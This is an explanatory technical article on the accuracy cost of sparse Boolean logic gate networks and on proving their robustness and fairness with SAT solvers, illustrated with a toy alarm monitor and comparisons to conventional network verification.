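# The Accuracy Cost of Sparse Boolean Networks Built for Verification

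## What sparse Boolean networks are and how their accuracy cost is measured

A sparse Boolean network is a trained model whose units are Boolean functions of a few input bits each. It passes ones and zeros through a circuit of logic gates or small lookup tables, much as a chip does, whereas an ordinary neural network multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the products. Researchers first pursued the idea for its speed. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, classified more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core. Sparse Boolean networks also appeal to researchers because of verification, meaning a mathematical proof that a model behaves as required on every input in some range, including untested ones. Such proofs matter most in safety-critical systems such as aircraft, cars and medical devices. But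 restricting a model to small Boolean functions may reduce its predictive accuracy.

### Why ordinary networks are hard to verify

Each unit of an ordinary network takes the outputs of many units in the layer below, multiplies each by a real-valued weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is usually ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Verifying the network means deciding whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output.

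If we knew in advance which ReLUs would be active (positive), the problem would reduce to a set of linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But we don't, and *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, built on this observation to show that the problem is NP-complete, repairing flaws in a 2017 proof. Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays this hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four units wide.

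A benchmark from the field's annual competition illustrates why. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how to turn a logical formula with *v* variables and *c* clauses into a ReLU network with one hidden layer of *c* + 2*v* units. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the network produce a particular output. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution, which is the textbook NP-complete problem. Verification has also been slow in practice. The competition still uses a set of networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, each with just 300 ReLU units. The original verification runs on them took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

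A proof may not hold for the deployed network, because verifiers mostly reason about exact real numbers, while the network computes in floating point, which rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the floating-point operations used to run them and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier the researchers tried gave wrong results for these networks. The 2026 competition has a rule for a milder version of this problem. A counterexample that violates the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns its tool full points, but does not count against a rival tool that reports a proof.

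### Why a SAT solver can take a circuit directly

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a Boolean formula. *BlindMarket* (2026) describes the standard way hardware engineers use one. They write the circuit as a formula, add the negation of the property they want, and run the solver. A satisfying assignment is a counterexample to the property, and if none exists, the property holds.

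A gate is easy to write as a formula. The gate *g* = *a* AND *b* takes three clauses: (not *g* or *a*), (not *g* or *b*), and (*g* or not *a* or not *b*). No two-input gate needs more than four clauses, one for each row of its truth table. Rounding is not a concern, because AND gives the same answer on every chip.

Sparsity keeps the formula short. A binarized neural network, whose weights and activations are plus or minus one, is also Boolean, and *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) encoded such a network exactly as a Boolean formula, which its authors believed was a first for a deep network. But each unit in a binarized network still sums many inputs, so its rule has the form "at least *b* of these *n* bits are one". Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, report that the translation used by earlier verifiers needs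 extra variables and clauses on the order of *n* × *b* for each such rule. For a unit that sums 784 pixels and has a threshold of half that number, *n* × *b* is roughly 300,000. They therefore built a solver that handles these counting rules directly, and it ran more than a hundred times faster than an unmodified one.

Verification is still hard in the worst case, because SAT is itself NP-complete. Low precision alone can raise the theoretical complexity further. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that verifying quantized networks, which compute with a few bits per number, is PSPACE-hard for some specifications, and such problems are thought to be harder than those in NP. The case for circuits is practical. Jia and Rinard point out that SAT solvers handle formulas of industrial size despite the theory. Logic gates give these solvers the kind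 of formula they were built for.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A *gate* here is any of the 16 Boolean functions of two bits, and a *logic gate network* contains only gates. A *lookup table* generalizes the gate by taking *K* bits and storing one output bit for each of their 2ᴷ combinations. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a table can hold any of 2^(2ᴷ) functions, so *K* = 2 gives four stored bits and the 16 gates. Six inputs give 64 stored bits and about 18 billion billion functions. Larger tables need not make solving harder. According to *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026), packing several related gates into one table can shorten the formula and let a solver infer more from a partial assignment.

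In the original design, the wiring between units is random and fixed, so training only picks the function at each unit. Some later variants, surveyed in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), also learn the wiring and the input thresholds.

Logic gates operate on bits, so numeric inputs must first be converted to bits. *Thermometer encoding* represents each number as a row of bits, each indicating whether the number exceeds a different fixed threshold. At the output, *group sum* assigns each class a block of bits and predicts the class whose block has the most ones.

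Take a monitor that decides whether a machine needs an alarm. It has two measurements, temperature and vibration, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A temperature of 0.62 exceeds the lower two thresholds and becomes 1, 1, 0. A vibration of 0.81 becomes 1, 1, 1. Call the bits T1 to T3 and V1 to V3, and let four gates vote:

| Gate | Votes for | Value at temperature 0.62, vibration 0.81 |
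|---|---|---|
| T2 AND V2 | alarm | 1 |
| T3 OR V3 | alarm | 1 |
| neither T2 nor V2 (NOR) | normal | 0 |
| not both T1 and V1 (NAND) | normal | 0 |

Alarm wins by two votes to none. Let ties go to alarm as well, since a missed failure costs more than a wasted inspection.

Six bits have 64 combinations, but only 16 of them can occur here, because a measurement that exceeds 0.75 must also exceed 0.5. Checking all 16 by hand shows that the circuit raises the alarm exactly when the two measurements together exceed at least three thresholds. With dozens of features and thousands of gates, there are too many cases to check by hand, so the SAT solver is used instead.

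The toy example also shows one way these networks lose accuracy. Temperatures of 0.51 and 0.74 produce identical bits, so no arrangement of gates can distinguish them.

### What there is to prove, and how to score it

A network is *locally robust* at an input if its prediction stays the same for every input within a stated distance. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the usual formal definition. For an input *x* with correct class *y*, the network must give *y* a higher score than any other class at every *x′* within distance ε of *x*.

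In the toy example, the allowed distance is one threshold up or down in each measurement. The machine at 0.62 and 0.81 exceeds five thresholds in total. The worst allowed change reduces that to three, so the alarm stays on and the prediction is locally robust. A machine at 0.40 and 0.55 exceeds only three thresholds. Lowering its vibration to 0.45 turns the alarm off, so (0.40, 0.45) is a counterexample.

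*Global robustness* covers all pairs of inputs instead of comparing inputs with a fixed reference. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as requiring that whenever two inputs are similar and the model's confidence on one of them exceeds a threshold, both receive the same label. Confidence is the number of ones in the winning block divided by the number of ones in all blocks. The threshold is needed because any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary, and similar inputs on either side of it get different labels. The toy network still fails. At temperature 0.10 and vibration 0.60 it predicts "normal" by one vote to none, a confidence of 100%, but at vibration 0.80 the vote ties and the alarm sounds. With only two output bits per class, confidence is too coarse to show that the first input is near the boundary.

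Given enough time, a *complete verifier* either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Incomplete methods compute approximate bounds and run faster, but they sometimes return "unknown".

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Verified accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and that also have a proof of local robustness at a stated distance. If both machines above were failing, the toy would have a clean accuracy of 100% on them and a verified accuracy of 50%.

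Conventional networks also have a large gap between clean and verified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained to be verifiable on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, and the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. The standard network reached 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% verified accuracy. A wider version had higher clean accuracy (85.37%) but lower verified accuracy (60.28%).

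That result does not prove that the wider network is less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the standard network. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the wider network would have had the higher verified accuracy, at about 74.6% against 72.6%. Verified accuracy depends on both the model and the verifier, so a model that is easier to verify can score higher without being more robust.

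### Accuracy cost depends on the baseline

The *accuracy cost* of a Boolean network is the clean accuracy of an unrestricted baseline minus that of the Boolean network on the same task. The cost depends on the choice of baseline, so the table compares the logic gate networks of Petersen and colleagues with four baselines. A negative cost means that the logic gate network was more accurate than the baseline. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits.

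| Baseline | Question it answers | Example | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dense network on the same coarse inputs | What do gates cost, leaving aside the loss at the input? | CIFAR-10 at four levels per colour: dense 50.79%, 48,000 gates 51.27% | −0.5 points |
| A network of similar inference cost | Which model is best on a fixed hardware budget? | MNIST: binarized network FINN 98.40% with 5.28 million operations, logic gates 98.47% with 384,000 | −0.1 points, with under a tenth of the operations |
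| The best conventional model | What does a user give up by going Boolean at all? | CIFAR-10: best fully connected network cited 74.3%, 5.12 million gates 62.14% | 12.2 points |
| A conventional model trained to be certifiable | What does a user give up who needs a proof in any case? | CIFAR-10: network from Ladner and colleagues 83.54%, 5.12 million gates 62.14% | 21.4 points |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss for the same family of networks is zero, 12 points or 21 points, depending on how it is measured. These figures are for networks from 2022. Later designs do better, but their measured loss would still vary in this way.

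In the table, "best conventional model" means the best fully connected network in the 2022 comparison, which left out ordinary dense convolutional networks. A certifiable convolutional network can therefore have higher clean accuracy than that model, even though its training lowers its accuracy. The comparison in the last row is incomplete. A user who needs proofs would need to compare verified accuracy, which Petersen and colleagues, whose goal was speed, did not report.

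A task can be too easy to show the accuracy cost. On the Adult census data, where the model predicts whether a person's income exceeds a threshold, Petersen and colleagues measured 84.8% accuracy for logic gates and 84.9% for a neural network. Logistic regression also scored 84.8%. Since a linear model does about as well as the neural network on this task, the near-tie is little evidence of what logic gates can express.

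Kresse and colleagues make the central claim in this field, that logic gate networks "are both verification-friendly and maintain strong predictive performance". They tested networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tabular tasks, two of them built from Adult-style census data. For these tasks and network sizes, the claim mostly holds, since the accuracies are comparable to those of the conventional networks in earlier verification work and most of the proofs succeeded.

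The approach could fail elsewhere in two ways. First, its accuracy could be too low on harder tasks. Bacellar and colleagues, who favour lookup-based models, concede that nobody has yet shown such models replacing large convolutional networks or Transformers (the architecture behind current language models) end to end.

The other is that accurate networks exist but are too large to verify. The biggest network that Kresse and colleagues checked has 900 gates, and the best CIFAR-10 network in the table above has more than 5,000 times as many. On MNIST, *LILogic Net* (2025) reports 97.96% accuracy with about 4,000 gates, while the most accurate network in its comparison reaches 99.35% with 1.27 million. That is about 300 times as many gates for 1.4 more points, though the designs differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Gate count is also not the only obstacle. When Kresse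 and colleagues tried to prove a global property on the German Credit data, which has just 16 features, they hit their eight-hour limit on nearly every model with more than 100 gates per layer.

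## How a logic gate network is proved robust or fair

Kresse and colleagues check whether a logic gate network is robust or fair by encoding the question as one Boolean formula and running a SAT solver on it. The formula describes two copies of the network, each with its own input, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs.

### The property

The property is the confidence-based one introduced earlier. If two inputs are similar and the network's confidence on one of them is above a threshold κ, the network must give both the same label. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) defined this property for conventional networks and applied it to both robustness and fairness.

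Robustness and fairness differ only in what "similar" means. For robustness, each numeric feature may differ by up to a set tolerance. A categorical feature, such as occupation, has distance 0 if the two values match and 1 if they don't. For fairness, a sensitive attribute such as sex must differ, while the other features stay within the tolerance. A credit model is fair in this sense if changing an applicant's sex never reverses a confident decision. The model could meet this definition and still rely on an occupation that mostly women hold, because the definition compares people whose occupations match.

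A violation of this property always involves two runs of the network. Athavale and colleagues therefore use self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger system. The global problem needs both copies because the solver has to choose both inputs. In local robustness, one input is fixed in advance, so one copy is enough.

### From gates to clauses

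Comparing the AND gate with XOR, which returns one when exactly one input is one, shows that some gates tell the solver more than others:

| Gate | Clauses | If *a* is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = *a* AND *b* | (not *g* or *a*), (not *g* or *b*), (*g* or not *a* or not *b*) | *g* must be 0 |
| *g* = *a* XOR *b* | (not *g* or *a* or *b*), (not *g* or not *a* or not *b*), (*g* or not *a* or *b*), (*g* or *a* or not *b*) | *g* equals *b*, which may still be unknown |

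Eight of the 16 possible gates are variants of AND and OR with some bits negated, and each takes three clauses. XOR and its negation take four. The other six ignore at least one of their inputs and need one or two clauses. The largest networks that Kresse and colleagues checked have 900 gates, so two copies need at most 7,200 clauses for their gates. In chip design, solvers routinely handle millions of clauses.

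The solver also needs clauses that rule out impossible inputs. A thermometer code of 0, 1, 0 would mean that a number exceeds its second threshold but not its first. For a feature with bits T1 to T3, the clauses (not T2 or T1) and (not T3 or T2) exclude all such codes. A categorical feature with one bit per category needs clauses that require exactly one bit to be 1. These clauses apply to each feature separately, so they still allow unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A counterexample may be one of these combinations, and a proof must cover them too, which makes it harder to obtain.

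The proximity constraint then limits each measurement in the toy alarm monitor to a difference of at most one threshold between the two copies. If the first copy's temperature exceeds the second threshold, the second copy's must exceed at least the first, which gives the clause (not T2 or T1′), where the prime marks the second copy. Four clauses of this form cover the temperature and four more cover the vibration. The two copies have 12 input bits in total, which allow 4,096 combinations. The consistency clauses leave 256 of these, and the proximity clauses reduce them to 100.

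### Counting the votes

The gates at the end of the network vote, so the formula has to express which class has the most votes and by how much. A SAT solver has no built-in arithmetic, so Kresse and colleagues count the votes with *sorting networks*, which are fixed circuits that move all the ones in a row of bits to the front. A sorting network consists of comparators, each of which takes two bits and outputs their OR followed by their AND, putting any one ahead of any zero. For example, the row 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 0. After sorting, the *k*-th bit is one exactly when the row contains at least *k* ones.

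Class A has at least as many votes as class B if, for every *k*, A's *k*-th sorted bit is one whenever B's is. Each condition is a clause with two literals. A strict win uses the same clauses shifted by one place.

The confidence condition also fits this form. Confidence above κ means the winning block has more than κ times the total number of ones. Adding a sorted row for the total turns this condition into a list of implications. For each *t* from zero upwards, if at least *t* output bits are one, the winning block must contain at least ⌊κ*t*⌋ + 1 ones, where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. For example, when κ is 60%, if at least 50 output bits are one, the winning block must contain at least 31 ones.

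None of this involves approximation, unlike the verification of conventional networks. Their confidence usually comes from softmax, a function that uses exponentials to turn class scores into probabilities. Existing verifiers could not handle softmax, so Athavale and colleagues replaced it with linear upper and lower bounds and implemented their method on top of Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks. Their proofs remain valid, but loose bounds can keep the method from proving a true property.

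The two kinds of confidence are also calculated differently. If one class gets 60 votes and the other gets 40, the share of votes gives a confidence of 60%. Training typically divides the vote counts by a constant called the temperature and then applies softmax. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) describes this method for lookup-table networks. With a temperature of 10, softmax gives the same vote a confidence of 88%. A threshold proved for a gate network therefore can't be compared directly with one proved for a conventional network.

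### The query and the search for a threshold

The complete formula joins these pieces with AND and adds the negation of the property: the first copy predicts some class with confidence above κ, and the second copy predicts a different one. The solver then looks for a satisfying assignment.

On the toy monitor, it finds one at κ = 90%. In the first input, temperature and vibration are both 0.40, and the network predicts "normal" by one vote to none, a confidence of 100%. In the second, both are 0.55. Each measurement has crossed one threshold, and the network now predicts "alarm", also by one vote to none.

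An engineer can check such a counterexample by running the network on both inputs. Other exact representations of Boolean logic have the same advantage. *Binary decision diagrams* store a Boolean function as a graph of yes-or-no tests. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) used them to represent the tables behind an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and every counterexample found in the diagrams was also a violation in the original tables. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder for a person to check, but modern SAT solvers can output a proof for a separate program to verify.

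Each query tests the property at one value of the threshold κ. If the property holds at some threshold, it also holds at every higher one, because it then covers fewer inputs. Kresse and colleagues therefore use binary search, lowering the threshold after each proof and raising it after each counterexample. Six queries narrow a range of 50–100% to less than one percentage point. Athavale and colleagues had already used the same search on conventional networks.

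The search can end at a threshold that no input exceeds, in which case the proof guarantees nothing. The toy monitor fails at every threshold below 100%, because the pair above is a counterexample to all of them. At 100% the property holds, but only because no input can have a confidence above 100%. Some of the thresholds that Kresse and colleagues proved have the same problem. Large output blocks make it more likely. If the winning class has 100 ones, a confidence above 95% allows the other classes at most five between them. One extra query, with a single copy of the network, can detect the problem by checking whether any valid input exceeds the threshold.

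A finished search proves the property only for inputs on which the network's confidence is above the proved threshold. Its value therefore depends on how many inputs in actual use meet that condition. If the threshold is 95% and few inputs do, even a correct proof gives almost no protection.

### The experiment

Kresse and colleagues used five tabular datasets, one of which was a new variant with five classes. They trained their three-layer networks with five random seeds and ran Kissat, a leading open-source SAT solver. Their eight-hour limit is generous compared with the annual verification competition, where Ladner and colleagues allow six hours in total for all the problems in a benchmark.

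A timeout gives neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the robustness or fairness of most German Credit models above 100 gates per layer remains unknown. The solver checks only the trained circuit, not the training data, and a small dataset can still produce a circuit that is difficult to verify. On German Credit, the practical limit was about 300 gates in total, a third the size of the largest networks in the study.

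Kresse and colleagues mostly plot their accuracies and solving times, but they give exact figures for one trade-off on the Adult census data. Enlarging every layer, including the output layer, gave an accuracy of 0.834. Enlarging only the earlier layers and keeping the output layer small gave 0.826, but made verification much faster.

This is the most direct measurement of how much accuracy a single design loses when it is made easier to verify. The network loses 0.8 percentage points and becomes much easier to check. The loss is small, but so is the room for improvement on Adult, where about three quarters of the people are below the income threshold and a model that always predicts "below" is right about 75% of the time. The 0.8 points are roughly a tenth of the network's improvement over that model. The result comes from one dataset, and a harder task with more classes could need the extra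 output bits more.

### Why counting is the hard part

The output layer matters so much because of the counters attached to it. A network with three layers of 256 gates and two classes has 128 output bits per class, and two copies of it have 1,536 gates. Batcher's odd-even merge sort, a standard sorting network, needs 1,471 comparators to sort 128 bits. Sorting each class's bits in both copies, plus the total in the first copy for the confidence condition, takes 6,781 comparators. Each comparator consists of two gates, so the counters contain about 13,600 gates, nearly nine times as many as the two networks.

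The counters also grow faster than the output layer. With 32 bits per class, Batcher's design needs 191 comparators per block, and with 128 bits it needs almost eight times as many. Adding gates to the earlier layers doesn't change the counters, which fits the pattern on Adult.

Size is only part of the difficulty, since 13,600 gates is still modest for a SAT solver. Counting is also hard for the solver because knowing some of the bits leaves the total uncertain. An AND gate's output is fixed once one input is known to be zero, but if 40 bits in a block of 128 are known, the total can still take any of 89 values. There are also about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 ones among 128 bits, so a solver makes little progress unless it can rule out many arrangements at once.

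Sorting networks help because their intermediate bits stand for partial counts, so a clause can refer to "at least 30 ones in this half" without listing the bits involved. A chain of binary adders is much smaller, at about five gates per counted bit, but solvers usually infer less from an adder whose inputs are only partly known.

The gates in front of the counters are easy by comparison. After three layers of two-input gates, each output bit depends on at most eight input bits, so a 256-row table describes it completely. The solver's work is to find which combinations of output bits can occur and whether any of them lets one class overtake another.

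Binarized networks require counting in every unit, while a logic gate network requires it only at the output, in the group sum that produces the confidence score. This makes the group sum the part of a logic gate network that most resembles a binarized network.

### The comparison with conventional networks

The gate networks were about as accurate as Athavale and colleagues' networks, or more accurate, but those networks were small enough for the global verification methods of 2024. Those methods could handle only about 15 ReLU units, according to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026). The comparison therefore shows that gate networks lose little accuracy relative to conventional networks that were also kept small to make a proof possible. It doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose relative to the best available model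 for each dataset.

The evidence on speed is weaker. Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce the runtimes that Athavale and colleagues reported in 2024, so they made no direct timing comparison. They also discuss earlier fairness verification by Biswas and Rajan, who used a different solver on a different type of model. Their method divides the input space by its categorical features and compares only inputs within the same part, which suits fairness but not robustness. Because the two studies differ in model, solver and treatment of inputs, a difference in their runtimes would be weak evidence about the effect of using gates.

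Conventional methods have also improved since. TwoSafe, a 2026 tool from Athavale and colleagues, handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer, deeper networks with six layers of 50, and inputs with up to 561 features. It encloses every value a layer can produce in a geometric shape called a *zonotope*. It tracks one zonotope for each copy of the network and another for the difference between the copies. Tracking the difference gives much tighter bounds, because two similar inputs usually push most units in the same direction. One of the test networks classifies particles in real time at CERN, and another recognizes human activity from wearable sensors.

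The tool also supports a weaker, symmetric property, which counts a change of label as a violation only if both predictions are confident. The original definition requires only the first to be confident. The symmetric version assumes that a person will review uncertain predictions anyway. In the toy monitor, the earlier counterexample at temperature 0.10 no longer counts, because more vibration turned a confident "normal" into a tied vote. The pair at 0.40 and 0.55 is still a violation, since both predictions have 100% confidence. A SAT encoding could adopt the same rule by adding a confidence condition to the second copy, which would require counting one more total.

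*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents another method for verifying global robustness. It splits the problem into cases according to whether the difference between two corresponding units is positive or negative, which tightens the bounds in each case. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues ran their tool on 817 problems, some from networks that classify digits, small photographs and traffic signs. Their definition of global robustness limits how far an output score may move and doesn't involve confidence, so these results are not directly comparable with Kresse and colleagues' either.

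Both newer tools are incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a true property however long they run, while the SAT approach always gives the right answer if it has enough time. In 2024, a gate network of a few hundred gates compared well with conventional networks, which were far behind on global properties. By 2026, the choice was between an exact method for small circuits and an approximate method for larger conventional networks with richer inputs. Finding out which is better for a given task would require training both kinds of model on the same data and proving the same property of each.

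### Sparsity does not guarantee a fast proof

Verifying a logic gate network is NP-complete. Any formula made of *c* clauses with three literals each can be turned into a network with two classes, "yes" and "no". The "yes" class gets one output bit for each clause, and two gates can compute each clause because the 16 gate types include OR with either input negated. The gate types also include constants, so the "no" class can have exactly *c* − 1 ones for every input. "Yes" then has more ones, and wins, only when all *c* clauses are true, so some input is labeled "yes" exactly when the formula has a solution. The problem is also in NP, because a proposed input can be checked quickly by running the network.

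*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves the matching result for binarized networks, where an OR of three literals takes five neurons. ReLU networks need an extra constraint to force their inputs to be 0 or 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this by requiring *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Gate networks don't need this constraint. Formulas and gate networks can be translated into each other with almost no overhead, so a gate network can encode any hard formula.

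The construction fits the network shape that Kresse and colleagues used, since three layers of 300 gates, wired correctly, can encode any formula of this type with up to 150 clauses. A modern solver handles such a formula easily, so the theorem alone doesn't explain the timeouts on German Credit. For those queries, the solver must determine whether one vote count can overtake another somewhere in the middle of the range, and ruling that out is probably harder than checking whether every clause can be true at once.

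Solving time depends on the kind of gates as well as their number. As the table of clauses shows, a zero at one input of an AND gate fixes the output, while the output of an XOR gate remains unknown until both inputs are known. In a long chain of XORs, the solver may have to try values for nearly every input before it finds a contradiction. Logicians proved in the 1980s that some contradictory sets of XOR constraints have no short proof in resolution, the system of reasoning on which most SAT solvers rely. They also proved that resolution has no short proof that *n* + 1 pigeons do not fit into *n* holes with one pigeon in each. Logic gate networks can combine both difficulties, with XORs in the hidden layers and counters at the output. Neither result means that a particular trained network will be hard to verify, because some solvers use linear algebra to handle XORs, and the intermediate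 bits of a sorting network can shorten counting proofs. But a gate count does not predict the solving time, which could differ greatly between two networks of equal size and accuracy.

### Larger networks remain unverified

Even compact image networks are larger than those in this experiment. The CIFAR-10 networks in *LILogic Net* have between 8,000 and 256,000 gates. The smallest has almost nine times as many gates as Kresse and colleagues' largest, and it classifies only about half of the test images correctly.

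In *LILogic Net*, single-layer image networks with fully learned wiring were the most accurate wherever they fitted in memory, but their shape also makes them hard to verify. Every gate in a single-layer network is an output gate, and the output layer is the hardest part to verify. With 8,000 gates and ten classes, each class has a block of 800 bits, and sorting one block takes well over 10,000 comparators. On Adult, a larger output layer raised accuracy slightly but slowed verification a great deal.

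No one appears to have published a proof about a larger logic gate network since 2025. The closest successor is Kresse and Lampert's work on controllers for simulated robots. Their standard controller has two layers of 1,024 six-input lookup tables, and they also trained one with 16,384 tables per layer. They describe the 2025 result as promising for safety-critical control, but they do not verify their own controllers. They measured robustness by adding random noise to the sensor readings and recording the robot's performance. This tests only a sample of disturbances, so it can't rule out a harmful one outside that sample.

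Verifying even the standard controller would be a much larger problem. A six-input table written out row by row takes up to 64 clauses, so two copies of the controller could need about 262,000 clauses, compared with 7,200 for the gates of the largest logic gate network verified so far. Shorter encodings of the tables would reduce that number, but the verification would still have to count the ones in each block of output bits, because the controller uses that count to set a motor command. Researchers have verified larger binarized and truth-table networks, but mostly for local robustness, which requires checking only one copy of the network over a small region around a known input.

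## What small Boolean circuits can and cannot represent

In principle, restricting a model to logic gates does not reduce its accuracy, because any neural network that runs on a digital chip is already a Boolean circuit. The chip stores inputs and weights as bits and computes the outputs with gates. Constantinides (2019), in *Rethinking Arithmetic for Deep Neural Networks*, separates two steps in the usual design of such hardware. The designer first rounds real numbers to limited precision, which changes the function slightly. A software tool then converts the result exactly into gates. Any accuracy a trained network loses in this process therefore comes from the rounding.

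AND, OR and NOT can together build every Boolean function, so a circuit needs no gate with more than two inputs. Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, extended this result to a trainable model that draws its gates and wiring at random from probabilities adjusted during training. They proved that for any Boolean function, some setting of these probabilities makes the model draw a correct circuit almost every time.

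These results assume that the circuit can have any size and wiring. In a logic gate network, the number of gates and layers, and usually the wiring, are fixed before training, and those limits cause the accuracy cost. Binarized networks can also express every Boolean function but had a reputation for low accuracy. Constantinides attributes this to designers keeping the layout of a real-valued network after changing what its units compute.

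### The price of arithmetic

Copying a conventional network gate by gate is expensive because multiplication is expensive. The standard array multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. An AND gate multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other, and adders sum the results. In the University of Hamburg's *Parallel integer multiplier (4x4 bits)*, every cell of the array has one AND gate and one full adder, which adds three bits and outputs a sum and a carry. A full adder takes five gates if both outputs share one XOR. Some positions have only two bits to add, and there a half adder is enough, which VLSI Verify's *array multiplier* builds from one XOR and one AND. For two 8-bit numbers the count is:

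| Part | Number | Gates each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gates | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| Full adders | 48 | 5 | 240 |
| Half adders | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Whole multiplier | | | 320 |

One of the largest logic gate networks yet trained, an image classifier from 2024, has 61 million gates. That many gates would make about 190,000 multipliers, with none left to add their results. Those multipliers could apply fewer than seven 3-by-3 filters to one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-20, a small convolutional network often used on these images, performs about 41 million multiplications per image.

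A real chip reuses the same multipliers, but a SAT solver needs the whole computation written out. According to *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (2023), the written-out circuit for a floating-point network grows roughly in proportion to the number of units and connections, multiplied by the size of the circuits for arithmetic.

The figure of 320 gates assumes that both numbers can vary. In a trained network the weights are constants, so many of those gates are unnecessary. For instance, multiplying an 8-bit number by 5 only means adding the number to a copy of itself shifted by two places, which takes about 30 gates.

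A few gates can sometimes replace a unit's arithmetic entirely. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit that outputs one when 1.15*A* + 0.95*B* − 1.05*C* is at least 0.52, where *A*, *B* and *C* are bits. Checking the eight possible inputs shows that it computes the majority of *A*, *B* and (not *C*), which takes four gates. Many other weights give the same eight outputs, so the exact values do not matter. Training gates directly assumes that useful functions often have small circuits like this one, which a translation of the arithmetic would miss. In *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues, 2020), rounding trained networks and converting them into arithmetic circuits lowered the accuracy on two sets of hospital data. It also often produced larger circuits than the paper's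 own method, which uses decision trees as an intermediate step.

### Most functions need enormous circuits

In 1949, Claude Shannon compared the number of Boolean functions with the number of circuits and showed that most functions have no small circuit. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of *n* bits. In a circuit with *G* gates, each gate computes one of 16 functions and takes its two inputs from the *n* input bits or from other gates. That allows at most (16(*n* + *G*)²)^*G* circuits, many of which differ only in how the gates are numbered. Correcting for the numbering and taking logarithms shows that *G* × log₂ *G* must be at least about 2ⁿ for there to be as many circuits as functions, so *G* must be at least about 2ⁿ/*n*.

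For 20 input bits, 2ⁿ/*n* is about 52,000 gates, and for 30 bits it is about 36 million. For a black-and-white MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, it is about 10²³³.

These numbers have little bearing on natural data. A typical Boolean function has a truth table as random as coin flips, and no model could learn it, because the rows in the training set would give no information about the others. The function for any learnable task is therefore atypical. A conventional network that performs a task also sets an upper limit on the size of the circuit the task requires. At 320 gates per multiplication, plus the additions, ResNet-20 with 8-bit numbers is a circuit of very roughly 20 billion gates. That is far too many to verify today, but far below Shannon's figure.

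Any efficiently computable function has a circuit of moderate size. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) replaces each gate in that circuit with a small group of neurons, which gives a deep network of moderate size whose units have few inputs each. According to Li and colleagues, about *B* log *B* gates are enough for a function that depends on at most log *B* of its *B* input bits.

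### How many input bits an output can depend on

Depth imposes a stricter limit than size. A gate in the first layer depends on two input bits. A gate in the second layer reads two first-layer gates, so it depends on at most four input bits, and each further layer doubles this maximum. After *d* layers, an output bit depends on at most 2ᵈ input bits, however wide the layers are. For tables with *K* inputs the limit is *K*ᵈ, so an output of two layers of six-input tables can depend on up to 36 input bits.

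Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, convert colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into 9,216 input bits. With six layers, each output bit can depend on only 64 of them, or 0.7%, which they suggest is one reason their gate networks fell behind on ImageNet-32. A network would need at least 14 layers for one output bit to depend on every input bit.

The limit matters much less for tables with few features. The Adult data in the study by Kresse and colleagues has seven features, and three layers can combine eight bits. Three layers can therefore represent a rule that tests one threshold or category per feature, if the wiring combines the right bits.

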